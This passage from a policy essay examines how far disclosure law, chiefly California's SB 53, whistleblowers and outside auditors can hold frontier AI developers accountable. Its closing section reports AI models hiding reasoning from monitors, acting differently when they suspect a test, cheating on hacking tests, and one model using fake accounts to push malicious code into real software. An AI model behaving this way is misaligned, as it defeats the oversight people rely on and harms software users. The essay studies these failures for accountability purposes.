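OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer for hacking, because OpenAI tested Astra for it and gave the model its highest rating, "critical". It is much less convincing for loss of control. If the older policy contains no assessment of that risk, OpenAI can't keep its promise to make one by pointing to that policy. OpenAI may have made the assessment privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework, with their results.

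The Midas Project compared a promise in OpenAI's framework with the company's report. SB 53 had made both documents compulsory, so the group didn't need a leak, a subpoena or access to a model. Developers were already publishing frameworks before the law applied, and OpenAI might have written something similar anyway, but breaking a voluntary promise would not have exposed it to a penalty under SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the project, told Forlini that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it."

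The allegation also shows that enforcement depends on officials, since The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53. OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations. By early December 2026, nearly three months after the allegation, California appeared not to have announced any penalty under SB 53 against OpenAI or anyone else. Prosecutors often take longer than that, and Bonta may have preferred to focus on the larger case. But for now, developers have no example to help them estimate their chance of being punished under SB 53.

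### Proposals in Washington

Congress had not passed a comparable law by the end of the year. In September a bipartisan group of senators, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A national law could cover companies throughout the country, and a federal agency could specialise in AI to a degree that most states can't afford.

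The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look at this work. The plan would address a gap in California's SB 53, which requires public transparency reports only when a company releases a model. Before then, a company whose models do most of its research could pull far ahead of its rivals and regulators.

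The White House has taken a voluntary approach. In October it joined some of the leading companies in publishing a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which outlines how the industry could work towards a standard that it would apply to itself. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a positive step in many ways but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The commitment's weakness is that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A promise made publicly alongside the president may be harder to abandon, at least while the president wants it kept.

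Federal action could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weaker national statute might replace it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If an agency wanted to use a company's unreleased models for something the public would object to, it could try to add secrecy terms to the contract, and the company might then have no duty to tell California about that use.

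## Whistleblowers, outside testers and auditors

SB 53 relies mostly on what developers write about themselves. An outsider who wants to check those statements needs an employee who will talk, a chance to test the model, or access to the company's records.

### What an employee must know, risk and report

Suppose again that a company's leaders use an unreleased model to search for private material on legislators. An engineer who maintains the usage logs might notice, but might also mistake the searches for ordinary research on public figures. A researcher who designs training runs probably wouldn't notice. The leaders could also give the work to a few loyal people or to AI systems.

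An engineer who recognises the abuse and reports it could lose their job and valuable shares and spend years in a lawsuit, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Javanese villagers faced the same problem when deciding whether to complain about missing gravel. At a US Senate hearing in September 2024, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired as co-leader of its Ethical AI team, described the whistleblower's position as "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", according to the San Francisco Public Press.

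The engineer also has to reach someone who can act. A journalist can publicise the story but can't demand the logs. A prosecutor can demand them, but usually only when they suspect someone has broken the law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in February 2024, told the same hearing that departing employees lost all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. They also had to promise not to tell anyone that they had signed, so outsiders couldn't know whether a former employee who didn't criticise OpenAI was content or had been silenced. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox revealed them.

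The next month, Saunders and 12 other people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give up such agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after those routes had failed.

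### Whom SB 53 protects

California's law grants part of what was requested in the letter. It gives the most protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely mainly on an older state law.

| Who reports | What the law protects them for reporting | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employees | Breaches of the law, and a serious danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
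| Other employees | Breaches of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Contractors and outside testers | Nothing | Nobody |

A covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

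Legislators cut these protections back shortly before the final vote. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments made to meet opponents' concerns removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and kept companies' assessments of the risks of using their models internally out of public view. Each change made it harder to check a developer's statements about the models the public knows least about.

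Excluding contractors from the bill's protections matters because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and companies hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that protecting too many people would invite some to use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the labs' worries about trade secrets seriously. Those worries are a reason to limit what people may tell the press, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from telling the attorney general, because the law already exempts whistleblower reports to that office from public-records requests.

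The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a developer for making misleading safety statements or breaking its own framework, even if no one has been injured. Some criticism of the law therefore goes too far, such as the San Francisco Public Press's description of employees as largely unprotected until harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe.

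Whistleblowers have weaker protection when they report abuses of power, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most insider misuse. If the engineer's logs showed the model breaking into legislators' email accounts, the older law would still protect the engineer for reporting it, because hacking is a crime. But neither law would clearly protect the engineer if the model had compiled the dossiers from data the company bought legally.

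The state's fine for retaliation is also small, at no more than $10,000. A company could lose much more in a lawsuit, but the employee would have to bring it. And the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a report might achieve nothing even if the employee who makes it is well protected.

### What departing staff made public in 2026

In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

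On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned and left the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. Coxon said their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

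Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" to solve the problem for AI far more capable than people. Hubinger was speaking for himself, but his reply is strong support for Coxon's account because he still worked at Anthropic and had little to gain by agreeing.

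David Robinson then resigned from OpenAI on 3 October. In his three and a half years at the company, he had led transparency work on the safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered too dangerous for more capable AI. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

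*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. OpenAI also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests, so its own checks could still stop a release. Robinson's complaint, however, was about the company's culture, which is hard to judge from a report on a single model.

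Coxon and Robinson mainly contributed informed judgements. These can help a regulator decide where to look, but a court or an inspector would need documents. People who pass on documents take a greater risk. Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work".

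OpenAI has not said what they shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether the public benefited or whether the company was right to dismiss them. Even if they had uncovered something serious, SB 53 would have given them little protection, because its list of permitted recipients does not include outside safety groups.

### What testers and auditors can establish

Outside testers and auditors can look for problems without waiting for an employee to risk their career by reporting them, but what they can find depends on how much access the company gives them.

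| Access | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether ordinary users can get past the safeguards | What the model can do without them, or how unreleased models behave |
| The model without its safeguards | Dangerous abilities that refusals would hide | That an ability is absent, since more skilled testers might bring it out |
| The weights | What further training brings out, and what happens inside the model | Who has used the model, and for what |
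| Internal records and staff | What the company knew, how it used the model and which tests it left unpublished | Anything that nobody recorded or that someone has deleted |

If a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, a tester using the public product learns that the safeguard worked on that attempt. Testing a version without safeguards shows whether the model can answer, which matters because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. A tester with the weights can also train the model on biology papers to see whether a poor answer understated its ability.

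The weights also let a tester look inside the model for a secret loyalty, though current methods can't rule one out. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, whichever of these kinds of access the tester has.

None of the first three kinds of access would expose the scheme against the legislators, because the model has no defect and does what its users tell it to do. An auditor would need the usage logs, some assurance that they were complete, and perhaps interviews with the people who kept them. Releasing the model's weights would not expose the scheme either, since people can study a downloaded model in detail and learn nothing about how its developer uses it in-house.

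Even testing the public product can be risky, because trying to defeat its safeguards may break the developer's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommended "safe harbors", rules that protect outside evaluators who act in good faith.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims against non-public information, including training processes, the allocation of computing power and records of how executives made decisions. They argue that tests of a single model can mislead, because a company can cause harm with a model it never releases.

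Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second requires more access, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation. They recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, auditors are much better placed to catch honest mistakes and careless claims than well-organised deceit by a company's leaders.

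### Who does the checking now

Governments already employ some testers. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. In August 2024 its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before and after release. The British institute still gets early access to some models, and its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

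Taxpayers fund these institutes, so they don't depend on fees from the companies they test. But at first both relied on voluntary access and could neither demand a model nor block its release. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can now evaluate models under the AI Act. Any government tester, however, would be a poor check on its own government if officials were misusing a model.

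Private testers include METR and Apollo Research. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from both, report that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public, and they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the tester publishes. A tester funded by donations does not depend on the developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission for deeper access and may fear losing that access after a harsh report.

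Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI, which would benefit from a larger market for audits. This is a reason to ask who would check the auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually direct evidence on this. It required many factories to commission a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the factory as a customer.

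Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years with 473 factories. About half the factories stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

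Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters.

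The old audits caught at most about one violation in eight. In the hypothetical disclosure chain described earlier, a record had an 80% chance of being true and complete. Lowering that chance to 12%, to match the old audits, would raise the sanction needed to deter a $100 million abuse from about $570 million to about $3.8 billion. If the new audit system cut missed violations by 80%, the sanction needed would fall to about $550 million. A corrupted audit can therefore undo most of a disclosure law's deterrent effect while giving the public the impression that someone has checked.

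The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories, and without that power, honest reports might have had little effect.

In an AI version, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditor and sometimes send a second team to repeat the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, but do not settle on one.

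It would be harder to do this well in AI than in Gujarat. Engineers can agree on how to measure particles in a chimney, while two AI testers may disagree because one is better at bringing out a model's abilities. There are also few qualified auditors to choose from at random. Experts move between companies, governments and research groups. Of those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study that Ziosi worked on, one is now at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for anyone moving from industry to auditing or the reverse. A long one would make auditors more independent but reduce the already small number available.

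### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. An auditor could leak a training method to a rival. Each additional copy of the weights also gives spies another target, and an auditor may have weaker security than the developer.

The danger is much smaller if the weights never leave the developer's machines. A tester can send instructions to the model there, or train a modified version, and take away only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive records on-site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to try to break into their systems.

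The comparison with accountants answers the objection about trade secrets better than the one about espionage. Few foreign governments would go to great lengths to steal from an ordinary company's accountant, but several might target the auditor of a leading AI laboratory. This is a reason to rely on a small number of well-protected auditors rather than give many people free access, even though a company can capture a small group more easily.

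Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share. This could help with ordinary secrets, but if the company's own model wrote the summary, it might leave out the misconduct the auditor was looking for. The auditor would need to control the summarising model or check a random sample of the originals.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Developers change their models and software so often that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic inspections, but the auditor would then need lasting access, which creates more opportunities for leaks. A developer could reduce that risk by giving the auditor a permanent record of how staff use the most powerful models, but not access to the models themselves.

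Under the proposal, auditors and companies could publish only a shortened or redacted report of even a thorough audit, and give the full version to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would often be enough to fix a mistake that the executives want to correct. But if the audit found that the executives were spying on legislators, giving them the report would only warn them, so the auditor would need the right to take it straight to a regulator.

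## How a developer can disclose and stay unconstrained

A developer can publish accurate system cards, admit auditors, answer a regulator's questions truthfully and still use its models much as it likes. Its leaders may move an abuse to where nobody is checking, or help write the rules on what gets checked. They may also be sincerely wrong about their own model, in which case their honest report will mislead everyone who relies on it.

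### Performing for an audience

People who know when they will be checked can prepare for it. Until 2004, American mutual funds had to publish their holdings only every six months, so a manager could buy respectable shares just before the date and sell them just after, a practice known as "window dressing". AI companies similarly know in advance when their regular summaries of internal risk are due under SB 53. Unpredictable inspections, like Brazil's audits of municipalities chosen by lottery, would be harder to prepare for, but SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections.

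*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that being watched can also worsen the decisions of people who have nothing to hide. An expert's employer benefits from learning how a decision turned out, but learning what the expert decided can do harm, because experts who want to look able may ignore what they privately know and do what people expect an able expert to do.

The numbers in Prat's abstract worked example fit an imaginary AI company whose head of testing has time to check for only one of two possible flaws. The model may reveal too much about biological weapons, a familiar danger, or it may have a secret loyalty, an unfamiliar one.

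1. The flaw is equally likely to be in either place. The tester is equally likely to be able or mediocre, and neither the tester nor the board knows which.
2. The tester gets a private hint about where to look. If the flaw is biological, an able tester always reads the hint correctly. If it is a secret loyalty, an able tester does no better than a coin toss. A mediocre tester is always guessing.
3. Suppose the board learns only whether the search succeeded. The tester then does best by following the hint, and finds the flaw five times in eight.
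4. Suppose the board also sees where the tester looked. If the flaw turns out to be biological, the board puts the chance that a tester who looked there is able at two in three, and the chance for one who looked elsewhere at zero. If the flaw turns out to be a secret loyalty, the board stays at one in two either way.
5. Looking at biology therefore never hurts the tester's reputation and sometimes helps it. The tester looks there every time, finds the flaw only half the time, and never finds a secret loyalty.

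The board also loses its chance to learn whether the tester is any good, since able and mediocre testers now behave identically.

The result depends on able testers being much better at recognising one kind of flaw than the other. If they could recognise a secret loyalty at least three-quarters of the time, following the hint would again be the tester's best choice, and the board would gain by seeing everything. Tests for secret loyalties are probably still far less reliable than that.

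Prat also shows that experts resist conforming only because they fear visible failure, so watching their decisions is riskiest when the results come late. This applies to developers preparing for a rare catastrophe, because the public can see at once that a company ran the expected tests but may wait years to learn whether they were the right ones.

The remedy is to release the record of a decision only once people can judge its results. Governments have long used versions of this. More than thirty countries had open-government codes when Prat wrote, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. There is less evidence that this leads to better decisions. Prat cites a finding that American pension funds, whose clients question managers about strategy, earned less than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns, but the two kinds of fund also differ in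 other ways.

Delaying disclosure would also help dishonest leaders. Executives who were using a model to search for private material on legislators would want to keep that decision secret until it had worked. A company could reasonably keep its testers' arguments private for a time, but an auditor should get the usage logs immediately.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts who must justify themselves to the public may invent reasons, or may act only on reasons the public can follow. A tester who has worked with a model for months might distrust it for reasons that would look weak in a system card, and so leave those reasons out.

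### When admitting a bias makes it worse

A system card is advice from a company that profits if readers find it reassuring. This is a conflict of interest, and virtually every policy on such conflicts relies at least partly on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this helps. Volunteers saw jars of coins only briefly and from a distance, then guessed the value of the coins in each. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, and others when they were high. The averages below are rounded.

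| What the adviser earned more for | Adviser's suggestion | Guess after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.50 | $14 |
| High guesses, without telling the guesser | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, after telling the guesser | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4. The guessers discounted the advice more once they knew of the bias, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their guesses rose by about $1.

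Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Some felt that a fair warning gave them moral permission to do so. Others expected the listener to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), a follow-up by the same researchers, studied both motives and found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side helped.

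Later experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. In some, it did less harm when advisers faced realistic pressures, such as feedback on their advice, penalties or professional norms. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that these encouraging experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who sincerely believes in a drug, or an engineer who sincerely believes in a model, gives no such signal. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to the coin-jar game and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

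AI developers compete for clients, and customers soon find out if a company has exaggerated how well its model writes code. But customers get almost no feedback on a claim that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the pressures that restrain advisers are weakest on the claims that matter most. An experiment in which strangers guess at coins is also very different from a company whose lawyers read every sentence. The finding that readers make too little allowance for bias probably applies to AI developers better than the finding that writers exaggerate more after disclosing a bias.

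One remedy is to put independent results side by side with the developer's own, and this already happens in a limited form. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its own results on models that their developers have also described, but readers have to find and compare the two documents themselves. Gujarat removed its pollution auditors' conflict of interest by changing who paid them, which worked better than a warning could have.

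### Records that outsiders can't use

A company that has to hand over its records can hide the incriminating ones by handing over far too many. The traditional method is to print everything and deliver hundreds of reams of paper. An AI developer could hide records this way at almost no cost by supplying the complete logs of thousands of agents, which would mostly record routine work.

Even a reader with unlimited time may not understand what a developer discloses. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. The engineers had full access to the design and the code, yet they couldn't say exactly where the error arose. A regulator with a copy of a model's weights would start from a worse position than those engineers. The copy would also show the system only as it was on the day of copying.

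A model's code doesn't show much of what matters, such as which employees can switch off a safeguard, who approves their requests, or how hard a manager pushes for a launch. To find out whether leaders were abusing a model, an investigator would have to trace the work from the person who gave the instruction to the person who used the result.

Some organisations can withstand public exposure. Journalists and researchers have described the American trade in personal data for years, yet the companies that buy and sell it have survived, partly because data is hard to trace to its source once it enters the market. Exposure that changes nothing can do damage if people conclude that everyone behaves this way. Some records should also stay private. An AI company's raw usage logs contain its customers' medical worries and business plans as well as evidence of any misconduct by its staff.

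*Transparent to whom*, an article on algorithms in companies and government, argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. If so, the remedy is to fund skilled readers as well as more documents. This has worked on a small scale. The Midas Project needed only two public documents to allege that OpenAI had broken SB 53, because its staff knew what to compare. Governments have gone further by hiring technical staff at bodies such as AISI.

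### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Companies can also influence what a law makes them disclose. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Senate Bill 1047, was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required safety tests and a way to shut a model down, according to *California's newly signed AI law*. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. Legislators softened the bill, for instance by replacing possible criminal penalties with civil ones, but Governor Newsom still vetoed it in September 2024.

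Newsom agreed that AI needed safety protocols but wanted regulation to rest on evidence and science, according to the law firm Linklaters in *A delicate balance*. He commissioned the expert report by Bommasani and colleagues, and state senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on its advice. The bill was at its strongest in July 2025. It then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in secret which bills may proceed. The committee released a weaker version on 29 August, and dozens of further changes followed on 5 September.

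| Subject | Earlier version | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets in safety plans | SB 1047 let the attorney general read the full plan | The state can't review what a company blacks out |
| Tampering with or theft of weights | July 2025 draft: report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if someone is hurt or killed |
| Largest fine | Original draft: $10 million | $1 million |

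The same round of changes removed outside audits and protection for contractors who report dangers.

Nobody has taken responsibility for these edits, which weakened California's transparency law. Less than two weeks after the last of them, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer" questions about who had asked for what. His spokesperson said that technology companies, advocacy groups, academics and the governor's office had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener met a trade group that represents large technology companies.

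The companies had the motive and the opportunity to influence the bill, and most of the changes suited them. *California's newly signed AI law* cites a New York Times report that Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had also pledged up to $200 million to two political committees supporting friendly politicians. This is good circumstantial evidence that lobbying mattered, though it doesn't show who was responsible for which change. Legislators had their own worries about driving away a growing industry. CPO Magazine reported that Wiener credited the second bill's success to closer work with the companies and the governor's office, and he may have been right that only a weaker bill could pass. The industry didn't get everything it wanted, since California makes large developers publish safety plans that Europe lets them submit to regulators in private.

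New York's experience was similar. The San Francisco Public Press wrote in September 2025 that New York's bill might have withstood the lobbying better, and noted its fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The version Governor Hochul announced three months later capped them at $3 million.

Companies that lose a fight over state regulation can turn to the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump threatened that month to punish states that passed such laws, and in December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that Andreessen Horowitz had already claimed that many state AI bills risked exceeding the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce.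 The threat of a lawsuit can help a developer even if no court ever accepts that argument, because legislators who expect a lawsuit may write a more modest bill.

The policy-tracking firm MultiState (2025) suggested that California and New York could better resist federal preemption if their laws matched. New York and Illinois have since followed California's SB 53, though laws that copy it may repeat its weaknesses. An easier remedy would be to require legislators to record who requested each amendment, which California did not do for SB 53.

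### Whether safety rules shut out cheaper rivals

Andrew Ng and others make the opposite accusation, that large companies want safety rules because the rules hurt their competitors. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it to comply, while a company with $50 million spends 10%. A developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to cover the cost.

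California offers only weak support for the idea that incumbents see safety law as a way to hurt cheaper rivals. Critics of SB 1047 did argue that it could burden small open-source developers, but *California SB 1047 AI safety bill passed state assembly* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those critics. Anthropic was the only large AI company to publicly support SB 53. Incumbents would presumably have been more supportive if they saw safety law that way.

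SB 53 also uses the standard remedy of exempting small companies from most of its duties. The San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that met its thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The drawback is that a small company could train a very dangerous model and still be exempt from most of the law.

The accusation may fit later rules better. A company can fight a law, lose, and then ask for a version that its rivals will find harder to obey. OpenAI may have been partly doing this when it asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Requiring a licence to train or sell models would create a far greater barrier than requiring developers to publish information, so Ng's objection applies more strongly to licensing than to disclosure.

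### When the enforcer needs the company

A government that relies on a developer's models has a reason to overlook what it learns about the developer. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If an agency builds its daily work around one company's model, suspending that company disrupts the agency's work. The developer's leaders know this and can take any threat less seriously.

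In the earlier hypothetical chain of disclosure, an outsider who understood an abuse had a 50% chance of getting someone to impose a sanction. If dependence cut that chance to 10%, the sanction needed to deter a $100 million abuse would rise from about $570 million to about $2.8 billion, even if every disclosure were still true and complete.

A state can depend on AI developers economically even if it buys nothing from them. A California watchdog agency estimated that AI could add more than $400 billion to the state's economy by 2030, and legislators debating SB 53 raised concerns about stifling innovation. But dependence doesn't always lead to leniency. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 although the company is based there. There is no well-documented case of an agency sparing an AI developer because it needed the developer's models, so for now the danger that dependence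 will weaken enforcement is an inference from the incentives.

Governments can reduce the danger by separating the agencies that buy from a developer from those that enforce the law against it. There is a precedent in accounting, where regulators pushed firms to separate their auditing from their consulting, as Loewenstein and colleagues note. The United States already has some of this separation, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general don't report to the Defense Department. That helps less if the president wants the company left alone. Buying from several suppliers would also help, as would public computing power. SB 53 calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, though one cluster could hardly replace a frontier developer.

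### When the developer doesn't know

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. A company can report only what it has noticed, and noticing is getting harder. In May 2026, AISI drew on 25 expert interviews in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and warned that oversight could become harder. By December, tests reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

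One of those properties is visible reasoning. Models often write out their reasoning, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. This helps only if the important reasoning appears in the text. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do this much reasoning without writing it down could also do a good deal of planning that developers would not see in the text.

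Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only what models do when instructed, and has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a behavioural evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can suspect a test without acting differently, but Anthropic's own audits, which looked inside the model as well as at its words, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

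Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the safety results are suspect but can't correct them.

An accident in Britain shows how difficult the correction would be. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, an earlier model called Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into real people's software. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid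 grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

Newer models did better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised the test. If two expert organisations with privileged access can't settle this, a citizen reading a system card can't either. Asking the models doesn't settle it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that when AISI questioned models that had cheated on hacking tests, the models described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

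SB 53 can do little about such errors, because it exempts false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. Nobody should be fined for an honest mistake, but the exemption may also protect a company that didn't look hard, if its ignorance seems reasonable.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought it was in a simulation. AISI followed this rule in its investigation, and any developer could adopt it immediately. The rule guards against dismissing bad results too easily, but it doesn't help testers detect a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. To detect that, testers need to compare how the model acts in tests with how it acts in ordinary use, which requires the same logs that would expose insider misuse.

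The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter go further in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), arguing that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. That could mean giving up a training method that produces a more capable model whose reasoning is harder to read. SB 53 doesn't require this, and a company that did it alone could lose customers to competitors that kept using the method.

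## Whether open-weight models spread power

Releasing a model's weights can limit its developer's power without anyone having to monitor the developer. Once thousands of organisations hold their own copies, the company that made the model can no longer decide who uses it. The argument that this spreads power has four premises:

1. People with the weights can leave a provider that treats them badly and keep using the model.
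2. Other developers can build on the weights instead of starting from nothing.
3. Any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model, and this competition lowers prices.
4. No single firm can then veto who uses powerful AI or what they use it for.
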